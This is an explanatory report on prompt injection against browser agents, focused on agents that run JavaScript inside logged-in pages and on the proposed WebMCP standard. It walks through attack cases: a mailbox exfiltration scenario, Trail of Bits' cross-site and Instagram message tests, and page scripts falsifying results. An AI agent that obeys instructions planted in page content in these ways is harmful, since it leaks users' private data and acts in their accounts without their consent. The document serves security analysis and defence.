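# Prompt injection when browser agents read web pages and run JavaScript in them

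## Web pages, browser security and how an agent reads and acts

A browser agent is a language model that reads web pages and takes actions in a browser on a user's behalf. The user types a request in ordinary language, such as for a summary of an article or a flight next Friday, and the model opens pages, fills in forms and presses buttons until the job is done. Some agents come with their own browser, like OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. Others work inside an existing browser, like Google's Gemini in Chrome and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. The user is often already logged in to email, a bank or an employer's systems in the browser the agent uses.

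In a prompt injection attack, an attacker writes instructions where the agent's model will read them, and the model follows them as though they came from the user. The harm depends on what the agent can do, and some agents can write JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, and run it inside the page they are visiting. Browsers have elaborate protections that keep websites apart, but their designers built them to contain hostile scripts, not agents working for the user.

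### Pages, scripts and sessions

A web page reaches the browser as text in HTML, a markup language that labels elements such as headings, links and form fields. The browser parses this text into a tree of objects in memory, the Document Object Model (DOM), which it uses to display the page. Programs can change the document's structure, style and content through this tree, according to *Document Object Model (DOM)* in MDN's reference for web developers. Most of these programs are scripts that come with the page. A script can add a paragraph, clear a form field, or wait for a click and respond. The DOM may therefore differ considerably from the HTML the server sent. It also differs from what appears on the screen, since it contains comments, hidden form fields and elements that the page's styling hides.

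An embedded frame, or iframe, is an area of a web page that loads a second document, often from another company, such as an advertisement or a payment form. The reader sees one page, but the browser handles two documents, each with its own DOM.

The web's basic protocol keeps no record of earlier requests, so sites recognise visitors by cookies, small pieces of data that a server sends to the browser. MDN's *Using HTTP cookies* describes the usual sign-in. The user submits a name and password, the server checks them and replies with a cookie containing a session identifier, and the browser attaches that cookie to every later request. The server accepts those requests as the user's own as long as the identifier stays valid. This logged-in state is called an authenticated session. The cookie does not indicate whether a person, a script or an agent caused the request.

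A site can stop scripts from reading a cookie by giving it the HttpOnly attribute. According to MDN's *Set-Cookie header*, the browser still sends the cookie with requests that scripts make, so a hostile script can use the session while it runs in the page, even though it cannot copy the cookie.

### Origins and the rules between them

Browsers sort web content by origin, which is the combination of scheme (http or https), host name and port number in a page's address. In an example from *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), `http://www.example.com/dir/page.html` and `http://www.example.com/dir/page2.html` share an origin because only the path differs. The address `https://www.example.com/dir/page.html` has a different origin because its scheme and default port are different. Leaving out the "www" also changes the origin.

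The same-origin policy stops scripts from one origin from reading another origin's data. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, give the example of a user who has a bank's site open in one tab and an attacker's site in another. The attacker's scripts cannot read or change the bank's page or its cookies, even if the attacker's page loads the bank's page in an embedded frame.

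The same-origin policy is in practice a set of rules that vary from one browser function to another. According to W3C's *Same Origin Policy*, a wiki page of the web's main standards body, one origin may generally send information to another but may not receive information from it. A page may link to a foreign site or submit a form to it. web.dev's *Same-origin policy*, part of Google's guidance for developers, explains that a page may also display the site's images and frames, but its scripts may not read what is in them. A ban on sending would have ruled out hyperlinks between sites, which the web depends on.

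Cross-site request forgery exploits the fact that a web page can send requests to other sites. MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)* gives the example of a user who is logged in to a bank and visits a hostile page, which submits a transfer form to the bank's server. If the browser attaches the user's cookie, the bank makes the transfer without the attacker having read anything. Sites defend themselves by putting an unpredictable token in their forms and refusing requests that lack it. They can also restrict when the browser sends a cookie with requests from other sites. These defences establish that a request came from the bank's own page, but not that the user intended it. An agent that opens the bank's page and completes the real form submits the right token and cookie, regardless of whose instructions it is following.

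In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker's script runs with the authority of someone else's site, usually because the site displayed input without first making it harmless. The same-origin policy offers no protection because the script belongs to the victim site's origin. According to MDN's *Cross-site scripting (XSS)*, the code can do anything the site's own code can do, including reading the site's pages and making requests with the user's credentials.

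Site isolation is a second line of defence in case the code that enforces the same-origin policy has a bug. Chrome puts documents from different sites into separate operating-system processes and limits what each process may do and receive, so a malicious page that bypasses the policy within its own process finds little data from other sites there. Chromium's *Site Isolation*, documentation from the open-source project behind Chrome, defines a site as the scheme plus the registered domain. This is broader than an origin, so two subdomains of the same registered domain may share a process. Site isolation covers all sites on desktop computers but only some on Android, where memory is scarcer.

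These protections target what software does without the user. Wang and colleagues point out that a person who copies data from one site and pastes it into another does not violate the same-origin policy, because that person has authorised the transfer. A browser agent can do this automatically, and the policy has no rule for it.

### One cycle of a browser agent

An agent works in a loop, observing and then acting. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a developer guide to letting the company's model Claude operate a browser, illustrates this loop with an example in which a user asks Claude to open a documentation site and explain how to get started.

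1. The application sends the user's request to the model, together with a list of the tools available.
2. The model replies with calls to those tools. Here it asks to load an address and then to read the page.
3. An ordinary program, the executor, carries out the calls in the browser and returns the results. In the example the reading comes back as five lines of text, one for each link, box or button, and each with a reference number.
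4. The model can now choose its next action, a click on the link "Getting started". The executor clicks, the browser loads a new page, and the model gets a new observation.

The loop ends when the model returns a prose answer instead of another action request. The model receives information about a page only through tool results and acts only through the executor, which makes the executor a natural place for checks.

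Such checks need careful timing because the model may request several actions in one turn, such as clicking on a search box, typing a query and pressing Enter. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the corresponding guide for agents that operate a whole desktop, advises applications that require human confirmation for consequential actions to request it before each action, since one turn can complete a multi-step task.

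Wang and colleagues describe an agent's interaction history, which records the user's instructions and the agent's observations and responses at every step, so data from one page may remain available after the agent moves to another. The history holds data from both the bank and the forum, even if the browser keeps the two sites in separate processes.

### What the agent reads

Agents differ in what they take in at the observation step, and many combine several forms. The table compares the main ones.

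| Form of observation | What the model receives | What it leaves out, or adds beyond the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | An image of the visible part of the page, with its pictures and layout | Leaves out everything further down until the agent scrolls, and the page's hidden structure |
| Extracted text | The page's wording, often with priority for the main article | Leaves out layout and most controls; whether hidden text gets through depends on the extraction |
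| Accessibility tree | The role and label of each link, button, field and heading | Often leaves out drawn graphics, video and frames from other origins; can add elements outside the visible area |
| DOM | The full structure of the document | Adds comments, hidden fields and elements that the styling conceals |
| Console and network logs | Messages from scripts, errors, and the address and status of each request | Leaves out the page's appearance; adds technical records that most users never open |

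Browsers and operating systems generate the accessibility tree for assistive technologies such as screen readers. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for computer-using agents, describes it as a representative model of the content on the screen. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents, describes it as a subset of the DOM that keeps only the elements relevant to presenting the content. The tree appeals to developers because it is short. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a single form field takes up more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of the tree. On some pages, however, the tree hides important interactions or lists them in an order that is hard for a model to interpret, and the agent has to fall back on screenshots.

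The difference between the model's input and what the user sees matters most for security. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) observes in a comparison of agent designs that an agent working from screenshots may have to scroll to find a button further down the page, whereas an agent that reads the DOM or the accessibility tree may already have the button in its input. That input may also include text that never appears on the screen, which a user watching the agent cannot vet. Attackers can put instructions in these invisible parts of a page, as Chaikin and Sahib note in *Agentic Browser Security*, an account of a flaw that their company, the browser maker Brave, found in Comet in 2025.

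Screenshots narrow this difference but don't make the agent safe. Anthropic warns that instructions inside images can also override the user's. If nobody is watching, an attacker doesn't even need to hide the instructions, because the model also reads visible text such as a comment under a forum post.

Reading logs also exposes an agent to more text from strangers and more of the user's secrets. A page's own scripts write many of the entries in the console log, so whoever controls the page controls that text. The addresses in the request log often contain secrets such as access tokens. Anthropic leaves both logs off by default and recommends that developers remove anything that looks like a credential before the model receives it.

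### How the agent acts

Most agents act by actuation, which means clicking, typing and scrolling in the page's interface. The model picks its target either by pixel coordinates on a screenshot or by an element's reference number. Actuation limits the agent to what the page lets a human visitor do, but in an authenticated session that can still include sending email and moving money.

Some agents can also run agent-injected JavaScript, which is code that the agent writes or chooses and runs inside the page. In Anthropic's toolset, the model writes an expression, and the executor runs it in the page and returns the result as text. The code has the page's full privileges, including access to its cookies and stored data and the ability to make requests to its own origin. Its access to the page's own scripts depends on the JavaScript environment it runs in. Anthropic keeps this tool off by default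 because it widens what a manipulated page could make Claude do. It tells developers to enable the tool only in sessions that hold no credentials, which excludes the logged-in browser that makes an agent most useful to its owner.

A site may also provide its own functions for agents to call. Each site-defined tool has a name, code that the site wrote, and a description of its inputs. WebMCP is a proposed web standard for offering these tools.

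### Indirect prompt injection

Until 2023, discussion of prompt injection mostly assumed that the attacker was the user, trying to talk a chatbot out of its restrictions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) named and gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content the model reads, such as a page or an email, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. The attacker only has to leave text where the model is likely to retrieve it, and needs no access to the victim's computer or the model's settings.

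They distinguished several delivery routes. An attacker may place the text on a public page or in a code repository, send it by email, or trick users into pasting it in themselves. The possible consequences in their taxonomy include data theft, fraud, intrusion into connected systems, the spread of malware, falsified summaries and denial of service. They also tested the attack on a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the Edge browser. Instructions on that page affected the model even when the user could not see them. These qualitative demonstrations showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it would work.

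Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to executing arbitrary code. The comparison was partly figurative for a chatbot that mainly produced text, but it fits a browser agent much better because the agent's next step may be a click in a logged-in account. Wang and colleagues accordingly describe injected text as acting like a script for the agent.

The cause is how language models take input. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts what comes next. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page all enter that sequence. An application can label the parts. Anthropic's interface, for example, marks page content as a tool result, though it returns that result in a message with the user's role. The label is also input, which the model has learned in training to take into account, but nothing in the model's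 architecture prevents the words after the label from acting as a command.

Databases have largely overcome a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker enters part of a database command into a web form and a careless application passes it to the database to run. The remedy is the parameterised query, which keeps the command separate from the input. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* states that the database engine then cannot interpret the input as an instruction. Language models do not separate instructions from input in this way. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore argues that developers should treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system with legitimate powers that an outsider can induce it to misuse. This description fits a browser agent,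 which holds the user's session and reads text from strangers.

Developers can try to detect injections, train models to prioritize real instructions over text in the data that resembles them, or mark for the model which parts of its input are data. In the NCSC's view, all of these methods add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that does not inherently make one. Anthropic's own guidance partly supports this view. The company trains Claude to resist injections and runs classifiers over what the browser returns, but still warns that Claude sometimes follows instructions in page content that conflict with the user's. Other products have had less protection. Chaikin and Sahib found that Comet, when asked for a summary, passed part of the page to its model without distinguishing it from the user's request.

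Better labels would not solve the problem, because an agent has to follow some of the instructions on a page. For example, a form may require the date in a certain format, and a checkout page may require an address before payment. A model that ignored all such instructions could not finish the task. It has to judge which ones serve the user's request, and an attacker can write instructions that appear to do so.

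The argument from tokens is about guarantees, not how often attacks succeed. Training may make failures rare, but the NCSC says prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be, as quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. The harm an agent can do when it still fails depends on what it can access. Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that if an agent can read content from several origins, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

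## What changes when an agent runs its own JavaScript in a page

An agent with a tool for running JavaScript doesn't have to work through the page's interface. One script can collect several hundred table rows that would otherwise take dozens of scrolls and screenshots. With this tool, an attacker who steers the model also gains some influence over code that runs inside the user's logged-in sites.

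### Tools that run script, and what their makers advise

Claude in Chrome (formerly Claude for Chrome), Anthropic's browser extension, has a tool named `javascript_tool` that runs code in the open page. Zenity Labs, a security company, published an analysis titled *Claude in Chrome*, written after the extension reached all paying subscribers in December 2025. It states that the extension is always logged in to the sites the user is logged in to, and that no setting changes this. *Use Claude Code with Chrome*, Anthropic's guide to connecting the extension to its coding agent, also states that Claude can use any site the user has already signed in to, such as Gmail.

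This is in tension with Anthropic's advice that developers who build their own browser agents enable script execution only in sessions that hold no credentials. The extension does have safeguards that a developer's own agent may lack, including a classifier that by default checks each action before it runs. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* also recommends a separate browser profile without access to banking, health or government accounts, but the user has to set this up. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists actions that always need the user's explicit approval, such as granting authorisations or permanently deleting emails, but it has no separate entry for running a script.

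Google's *Chrome DevTools for agents* describes a program that gives coding agents access to Chrome's debugging tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to tools. One of the program's tools, `evaluate_script`, lets an agent run JavaScript in a page. Even a reduced version with only three tools includes script execution, along with navigation and screenshots. Google warns that connected agents can inspect and change any data in the browser. By default, the program starts Chrome with a separate profile that doesn't have the user's everyday logins. If the user instead connects it to a Chrome that is already running and approves a dialog, it can access every open window of that browser's profile.

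The MCP version of Playwright, a widely used browser-automation library, has two tools for running scripts. According to Playwright's *Code Execution*, `browser_evaluate` runs code inside the page, while `browser_run_code_unsafe` runs it outside the page, in the Playwright server process. Playwright calls the unsafe tool "RCE-equivalent", meaning that whoever controls the code has as much power as an attacker who can run programs remotely on that computer. Its guidance still suggests the tool for fairly ordinary jobs, such as multi-step tasks and work in embedded frames. An operator can list the origins the browser may contact, but Playwright's *Configuration* describes such lists as a convenience and "not a security boundary", because someone can deliberately get around them.

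In July 2026, the open-source framework Browser Use also included script execution in its default tools. Browser Use's *Available Tools* recommends the `evaluate` tool for advanced interactions and data extraction, with no warning about trust.

### Where the code runs and what it can reach

The path from the model to the page and back is much the same in all these products.

1. The model writes the code as text in a tool call.
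2. The executor passes that text to the browser. An extension can use the functions that browsers provide for extensions. A separate program such as Playwright uses the Chrome DevTools Protocol, the interface through which debugging tools control Chrome.
3. The browser runs the code inside the page, under the page's origin.
4. The executor turns the resulting value into text and returns it to the model, where it joins the interaction history.

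The browser runs the agent's code under the page's origin, so it treats that code much like the site's own. The code can read the whole DOM, including hidden form fields and the anti-forgery tokens that sites put in them. It can also read the site's local storage, where some sites keep login tokens, and any cookies without the HttpOnly attribute.

A script can also make requests to the site's server in the user's session and read the replies. It can therefore reach parts of the site beyond the page on the screen, such as an order history or account settings, even if the user has not opened them.

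The same-origin policy still applies to the agent's code, so a script cannot read another site's pages, and can read its responses only if that site allows it. But the policy does not restrict the model. The model can run one script in a webmail tab, receive the result as text, and write that text into another script for a tab on a different site. This moves data between origins without either script violating the policy.

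Google describes an unrestricted agent under an attacker's control as "effectively a Site Isolation bypass". Roesner and Kohlbrenner reach the same conclusion about the least restrictive of the seven products they studied.

### Main world and isolated world

Browsers can run several JavaScript environments in one page. The page's own scripts run in the main world. An isolated world is a separate environment that shares the DOM but not the page's variables. Extensions normally run their content scripts, the code they place in a web page, in an isolated world.

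*Content scripts*, Google's guide for Chrome extension developers, illustrates the separation with a button. The page's script sets a greeting to "hello" and attaches the name Bob to the button. A content script sets a variable of the same name to "hola" and attaches the name Roberto under the same label. When the user clicks, both greetings appear, each with its own name. Neither script overwrites the other's values, even though both work on the same button.

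The choice of world also determines which content security policy (CSP) applies. Sites use a CSP to restrict which scripts may run in their pages and which servers those pages may contact, as a second defence against XSS. Code that an extension puts in the main world is subject to the page's policy. An isolated world has its own policy, which by default forbids running text as code. A model's script arrives as text, so an extension cannot simply evaluate it there and must run it another way.

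According to *When your user is an AI agent*, a personal post by a member of Google's DevTools team, code sent through the DevTools Protocol, a debugging interface, runs in the page regardless of the site's Content Security Policy (CSP). The protocol's designers assumed that a trusted developer would be using it, so it also gives access to data that no script in a page can read.

| | Code in the main world | Code in an isolated world | Program using the DevTools Protocol |
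|---|---|---|---|
| The DOM | This page | This page | Every open tab |
| Variables and functions of the page's scripts | Yes | No | Yes, by running code in the page |
| HttpOnly cookies | Cannot read them, though the browser sends them | Cannot read them, though the browser sends them | Can read them |
| CSP rules on running the code | The page's | The isolated world's own | None |

A site's CSP can still restrict which servers main-world code contacts, which makes it harder to send stolen data straight from the page to an attacker. The CSP does not restrict what the agent does with the code's result, so an agent that can open web addresses or send messages could pass the data on that way.

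### Why the agent cannot trust its own script's result

Any script in the main world can replace the functions that other scripts there rely on, including many built into the browser. This has legitimate uses, such as adding a missing feature to an old browser. Duo's *Message Passing and Security Considerations in Chrome Extensions* notes that an extension developer who wants to override browser functions this way has to leave the isolated world, because changes made there do not reach the page.

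An attacker who controls a page can replace a function that the agent's code is likely to call, because the page's scripts run first. The replacement function receives any data the agent's code passes to it and returns whatever the attacker chooses. The executor then sends the returned value to the model as text. If the model wrote the code to count the items in a basket, for example, it may get a false number or a new set of instructions. If the model put some of the user's data into the code, the attacker may obtain that too.

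Running the code in an isolated world prevents this kind of replacement, but the DOM remains shared, so a script that works correctly will still return a false price if the page contains one. This can also happen on a legitimate site that displays text from its users. An attacker who comments on a forum cannot replace the forum's functions, but a script that collects the comments will return the attacker's along with the rest. Anthropic therefore tells developers to treat the value a script returns as untrusted input and to log the code that Claude writes.

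A more dangerous version of this problem appeared in 2005 in Greasemonkey, a Firefox extension that lets users add their own scripts to websites. Greasemonkey gave those scripts functions that ordinary page scripts lacked, including one for requesting data from other addresses. eWeek's *Greasemonkey Gets Security Makeover* reported that in version 0.3.4 a page's scripts could access these functions through events the browser sends when the DOM changes. The request function also accepted the addresses of local files, so a hostile site could read the user's hard drive.

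Mark Pilgrim, who found the Greasemonkey flaw, warned that a user script with the default setting ran on every site and so exposed every local file to every site the user visited (quoted in Gruber, 2005). An attacker could then send the contents anywhere. *Greasemonkey Flaw Prompts Critical Uninstall Warning* (Naraine, 2005) reported that developers advised users to uninstall the affected versions. The official vulnerability record, INCIBE's *CVE-2005-2455* (2005), confirms the access to files and adds that sites could list the user's installed scripts and read data those scripts had saved, but it rates the flaw as medium in severity.

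The first fix, version 0.3.5, disabled the special functions. Willison (2005), in *Understanding the Greasemonkey vulnerability*, pointed out that many of the more interesting user scripts would not work without them. Version 0.5 moved user scripts out of the page into a separate sandbox, which is essentially the idea behind isolated worlds.

The precedent shows what can go wrong when powerful code shares an environment with a hostile page, but it applies only partly to agents. JavaScript that an agent injects usually has only the page's own privileges, so an attacker gains little by interfering with it on his own site. The model that reads the result is a more valuable target because it may have access to the user's other sites. An attacker can still reach the model through what the script returns, even when a sandbox protects the script from the page.

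### The agent as a confused deputy

A browser agent in a logged-in session is the kind of confused deputy that the NCSC warns about, so a stranger with no access to the account may be able to act in it by leaving text for the agent to read. The site cannot detect this misuse because, as Zenity Labs observes, the agent's actions look the same as the user's.

Prompt injection doesn't require JavaScript, but an agent that can run scripts gives an attacker more authority with a single mistake. A misled agent that works by clicking has to make a series of wrong decisions, and the user, a classifier or the model itself may detect the problem at each one. With a script tool, one wrong decision can start a program that carries out the whole series of actions.

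Google (2026) likewise tells agent developers that safety can't be guaranteed inside the model. In practice, though, a model that almost never follows injected instructions would seldom be a confused deputy.

People disagree about how much a script tool adds to an agent's existing powers. *When your user is an AI agent* compares the risk on a developer's own machine to that of giving a program access to the terminal. A coding agent with such access could read the browser's cookie file anyway, and developers routinely run installation scripts that could do the same. This argument is reasonable when a developer is watching an agent test a website, but it is much weaker for an assistant in an ordinary user's browser, because that assistant has no terminal access. The post itself treats agents that browse the web unattended as the least solved case.

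Chromium's *Chrome DevTools Frontend Security Policy & Threat Model* takes a similarly narrow view of the AI features built into Chrome's debugging tools. Running code is an intended function there, so prompt injection counts as a vulnerability only if it crosses origins or runs protocol commands without authorisation. Otherwise Chromium classes it as a functional bug. The origin boundary is clear and testable, but a single origin may contain much of a user's private information. If an injected email causes a script to run in the user's webmail, the script crosses no origin, so it would count as a vulnerability only if it qualified as an unauthorised command.

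Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published in January 2026, analyses the problem by following the data. The security company divides an agent's surroundings into four trust zones:

- the chat context, which holds the conversation and the agent's local state
- third-party servers, usually including the one that runs the model
- browsing origins, with each website as a zone of its own
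- the external network, including sites that attackers control

Each tool moves data between zones, and Trail of Bits groups the unwanted movements into four classes. The right-hand column of the table shows how each class applies to a tool that runs JavaScript.

| Class | Movement of data | How a script tool can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Untrusted data enters the chat context | The returned value contains an attacker's text |
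| CTX_IN | Sensitive data from a site enters the chat context | The code reads the page, its storage or other parts of the site |
| REV_CTX_IN | Data from the chat context changes something on a site | The code submits a form or changes a setting |
| CTX_OUT | Data from the chat context reaches the external network | The code sends a request |

Each movement may do limited harm by itself, but Trail of Bits stresses that combining them is dangerous. An injection alone can falsify an answer. If the agent also has a way to send data out, the injection can leak the conversation, and if the agent can fetch private data from the user's sites, the attacker can steal that too. A script tool can cause all four movements, while most tools cause one or two.

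Trail of Bits tested several agentic browsers and demonstrated attacks of increasing severity. Injected text in a document was enough to make an agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. When a user asked for a summary of a hostile page, the agent opened a login link that silently signed the user in to an attacker's account, where the user might enter private information. In a cross-site attack, instructions in a document from one source led the agent to fetch a page from a service where the user was logged in, extract the user's name and send it out, which was possible because the agents reused the browser's cookies for their own requests. The testers could also infer a user's location from personalised search results.

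In the test closest to everyday use, an attacker sent the user a direct message on Instagram that contained instructions for the agent. When the user asked for a summary of the page or the latest message, the agent followed those instructions, collected contact names or snippets of other conversations, and passed them on.

Trail of Bits found that the models' training was no real obstacle and that testers could usually get around the products' guardrails. It published no success rates, and it withheld the products' names because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure. The tests therefore show that such attacks were feasible in real products, but not how often they would succeed or which products are still vulnerable. They also provide little direct evidence about agent-injected JavaScript, because the attacks as described relied on abilities such as opening pages, searching and reading.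 Removing a script tool would not have prevented them.

### A mailbox with one hostile message

An attacker could send a user an email containing an instruction to collect the user's other messages and pass them on. An agent would read that instruction when the user asked it to summarise the morning's email. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* gives a similar example, in which an email contains a hidden instruction for Claude to forward other emails to the attacker. If the model follows such an instruction, the damage depends on its tools.

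If an agent can only read the open page and write an answer for the user, an attacker can still corrupt that answer, for instance by making it leave out a warning from the bank or invent an urgent request from a colleague. The contents of the mailbox go to the company that runs the model, as they would without an attack, but the attacker has no direct way to receive them. That changes if the agent can open any web address it chooses, or if the application automatically loads images or links in the agent's answer, because either can send data out in the address itself. Many products that seem read-only have one of these abilities.

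If the agent can also click and type, it can open messages that were not on the screen, search for words such as "invoice", and forward what it finds to the attacker, since the mail service can send to any address. The attacker may also gain access to other accounts, because many sites send login links and password resets by email. But the agent has to do all this through the interface, so each message takes several steps, the user may see them happen, and the product can require confirmation before the agent presses send.

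Once the agent can run code in the mail page, it no longer has to go through the interface. A script can read the page's hidden fields and storage, and use the session to request messages the page has never displayed. Whether it can send mail directly depends on how the service is built, but the script may be able to make any request that the service accepts from its own page. It could retrieve hundreds of messages in the time a clicking agent takes to open one, and little of this would appear on the screen.

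The browser's rules still limit what the script can do. It cannot read an HttpOnly session cookie, so the attacker cannot easily take over the session from another computer. It also cannot read the user's bank page in another tab, and the site's CSP may stop it from contacting an unfamiliar server. These rules do little to protect the mail itself, because sending a message from the user's account involves only the mail service's origin.

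Code also makes supervision harder. Most users would understand a request to send a message to an unknown address, but they can't tell what they are approving when an agent asks to run 40 lines of JavaScript on a mail site. A rule that checks for clicks on the send button will miss a script that bypasses the button. An automated reviewer can read the code, but it has to work out what the code will do in a page whose contents and functions someone else may control.

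In this example, an attacker can already steal mail by getting the agent to click, so running scripts adds little to what the attacker can do. It does let the attacker work faster, take more data, and reach data that the interface does not show. Scripts make a much larger difference for an agent that could otherwise only read, because they give it its only way to act.

### How far the comparison with cross-site scripting holds

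Zenity Labs calls the combination of prompt injection and script execution "XSS as-a-service". The two attacks have similar consequences, since each lets an outsider influence code that runs with a site's authority and the user's session. Their causes are also related, because both depend on a system treating data as instructions. Trail of Bits compares its Instagram test to persistent XSS, in which a site stores an attacker's input and displays it to other users.

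The comparison is less helpful for deciding who can fix the problem. XSS needs a flaw in the site, and a site can largely prevent it for all its visitors by making input harmless before displaying it. Prompt injection works even on a site that does this. Instagram can correctly display a hostile message as plain text that no browser would run, and an agent may still act on it. The site's owner cannot prevent this by escaping characters, because the attack consists of ordinary words.

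The attacker also has less control than in XSS, where he writes the code and the browser runs it as written for anyone who opens the page. With an agent, he has to get a model to write or pass on the code. The model may refuse or make a mistake, and only users whose agent has a script tool are exposed. Trail of Bits calls its false-information attack "functionally identical" to XSS, but that goes too far, because no script ran and the attack changed only the model's response to the user. Because the code goes through a model, defenders can also intervene in ways they can't with XSS, such as checking the code before the executor runs it.

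Prompt injection is worse in another respect, because it can reach other sites the agent has open. An XSS flaw in a forum gives the attacker the user's forum account but doesn't, by itself, give access to the user's bank. If an agent reads the forum with the bank open in another tab, an attacker may be able to use the agent to act there too.

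## Tools defined by the site compared with code written by the agent

When an agent writes its own JavaScript, the site has little influence over what that code does. With WebMCP, the site writes functions for particular jobs, such as searching a catalogue or booking a table, and the agent chooses which one to call and supplies the inputs. Google and Microsoft, which lead the work on the proposal, promote it mainly as a way to make agents faster and more reliable. Some supporters also consider it safer than letting agents navigate pages on their own. Most of the evidence on whether it is safer comes from specifications, official guidance and reviews, which describe what the design allows but not how often problems occur.

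### How a page offers a tool

*WebMCP*, a draft specification from the Web Machine Learning Community Group, defines tools as JavaScript functions with natural-language descriptions and structured schemas that list each function's inputs and their types. This format comes from MCP, but WebMCP tools run in the web page instead of on a separate server.

Menon (2026), in *WebMCP*, gives the example of a restaurant's website. Instead of leaving an agent to guess which element is the date picker and which button confirms the booking, the site can offer a `book_table` tool that takes a date, a time and a party size. The page's script might register it like this:

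```
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "book_table",
  description: "Book a table at this restaurant",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      date: { type: "string" },
      time: { type: "string" },
      partySize: { type: "integer" }
    },
    required: ["date", "time", "partySize"]
  },
  async execute({ date, time, partySize }) {
    return await makeBooking(date, time, partySize);
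  }
});
```

The unofficial community guide *WebMCP* divides the process into five steps. For the restaurant they would be:

1. The page registers the tool with the browser when it loads.
2. The agent asks the browser for the page's current tools and receives their names, descriptions and schemas.
3. The user asks for a table for four on Friday at eight. The model selects `book_table` and supplies the three arguments.
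4. The browser runs the site's function inside the page, in the user's session.
5. The function returns a result, such as a confirmation or a message that the restaurant is full, and the agent continues from there.

The model has to decide whether to call a site's tool using only the tool's name, description and schema, all of which the site wrote, because it doesn't receive the function's code.

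A site can also turn an HTML form into a tool. According to the introductory guide *What Is WebMCP?*, the developer adds a name and description to the form and a description to each field, and the browser builds the schema from them. Developers call this the declarative version of WebMCP and call the version that uses a script the imperative version.

By default, only the page and embedded frames from its own origin can register tools, according to Google's documentation site, Chrome for Developers (2026). A frame from another origin needs the page's permission. Other sites cannot see or call a page's tools unless the page lists their origins, according to Google's security advice for tool developers on the same site. Google recommends listing only origins with which the site would share the same data anyway, since even a tool that only looks up a user's favourite products reveals something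 about that user.

### Where the proposal stands

Chrome has offered WebMCP since version 149 in an origin trial, a public test in which sites sign up to use an unfinished feature with ordinary visitors. Edge has its own trial from version 150, and Brave has experimental support. OpenAI added WebMCP to the browser in its ChatGPT desktop app on 25 August 2026, Search Engine Journal reported. In October, Journal du Net's *Comment ouvrir votre site aux agents IA avec WebMCP* described ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex as the only mainstream agents with native support.

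Although this list of agents is short, many sites offer tools. Journal du Net reports that WebMCP has been on by default for all shops on the e-commerce platform Shopify since 5 August, and that the network company Cloudflare can insert tools into a customer's site without changing the site's code.

The WebMCP proposal is still changing. *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) lists several functions that the proposal's editors removed or moved within a few months. WebMCP is a draft from a W3C community group and is not yet on the path to becoming a standard, although in June 2026 the group was preparing to transfer it to a working group, which can produce standards.

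The written security analysis has lagged behind the software. In February 2026, Di Maio, a member of the group, pointed out that the specification's security section contained only a link to a separate document. In May, according to W3C minutes, nobody had yet drafted a formal threat model, a systematic account of who might attack the system and how. W3C's security specialists were drafting one by August.

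The W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews new features for their effect on the web as a whole, has not reached a verdict on WebMCP. Its public record of the review, *Incubation* (2026), includes an interim statement from 26 October. In it, the TAG acknowledges that WebMCP addresses real problems of speed, cost and brittleness, but lists concerns, mostly about accessibility and architecture, that "ought to be addressed before WebMCP ships". The TAG plans to cover the security of agentic browsing in a separate document.

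Browser makers outside the two sponsoring companies are divided. The team behind WebKit, Safari's browser engine, formally opposed the proposal in June 2026. A reviewer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, proposed a neutral position around the same time, according to Osman, who writes about accessibility. In October, Google's Dominic Farolino told the TAG that WebMCP's editors were working with Mozilla on changes to win its support.

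### Four ways of using a page

WebMCP adds a fourth option to the three agents already have. The model makes the choice in all four, so an attacker who steers the model can misuse any of them. The table shows what an attacker gains from each option and what a defender can check.

| | Reading | Actuation | Agent-injected JavaScript | Site-defined tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the code | The agent's developer | The site, behind its buttons and forms | The model | The site |
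| Who decides that it runs | The model | The model, by choosing a control | The model | The model, by choosing a tool and its arguments |
| What it can reach | Whatever the chosen form of observation includes | Whatever the interface offers a visitor | The page's DOM and storage, and requests to the site in the user's session | Whatever the site's function does, up to everything the site's own scripts can do |
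| What the model gets back | Text or an image | The changed page | The value the code returns | The value the site's function returns |
| What a defender can check beforehand | The page's origin | The origin, the label of the control and any text to be typed | The code, though not reliably its effect | The tool's name, description and arguments, but usually not its code |
| What a hostile site can falsify | The whole page | The labels and what the controls do | The page's data and, in the main world, the functions that the code calls | The description, the hints, the action and the result |

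The bottom row is discouraging for all four, because a hostile site controls its own pages. WebMCP's main advantage is in the row above. A person or a program can learn much more from a call to `book_table` with a date, a time and a party size than from a click at a set of coordinates, and can judge the call far more easily than a script.

Infobae's *Google prepara nuevas restricciones para frenar a los agentes de IA* (2026) describes a permission system Google is exploring, in which the browser itself would limit which sites an agent may visit and whether it may click or type there. With only a general permission to click, the browser might not distinguish a button that goes to the next page from one that deletes data. It could apply different rules to site-defined tools called `next_page` and `delete_account`, provided the site has named them honestly.

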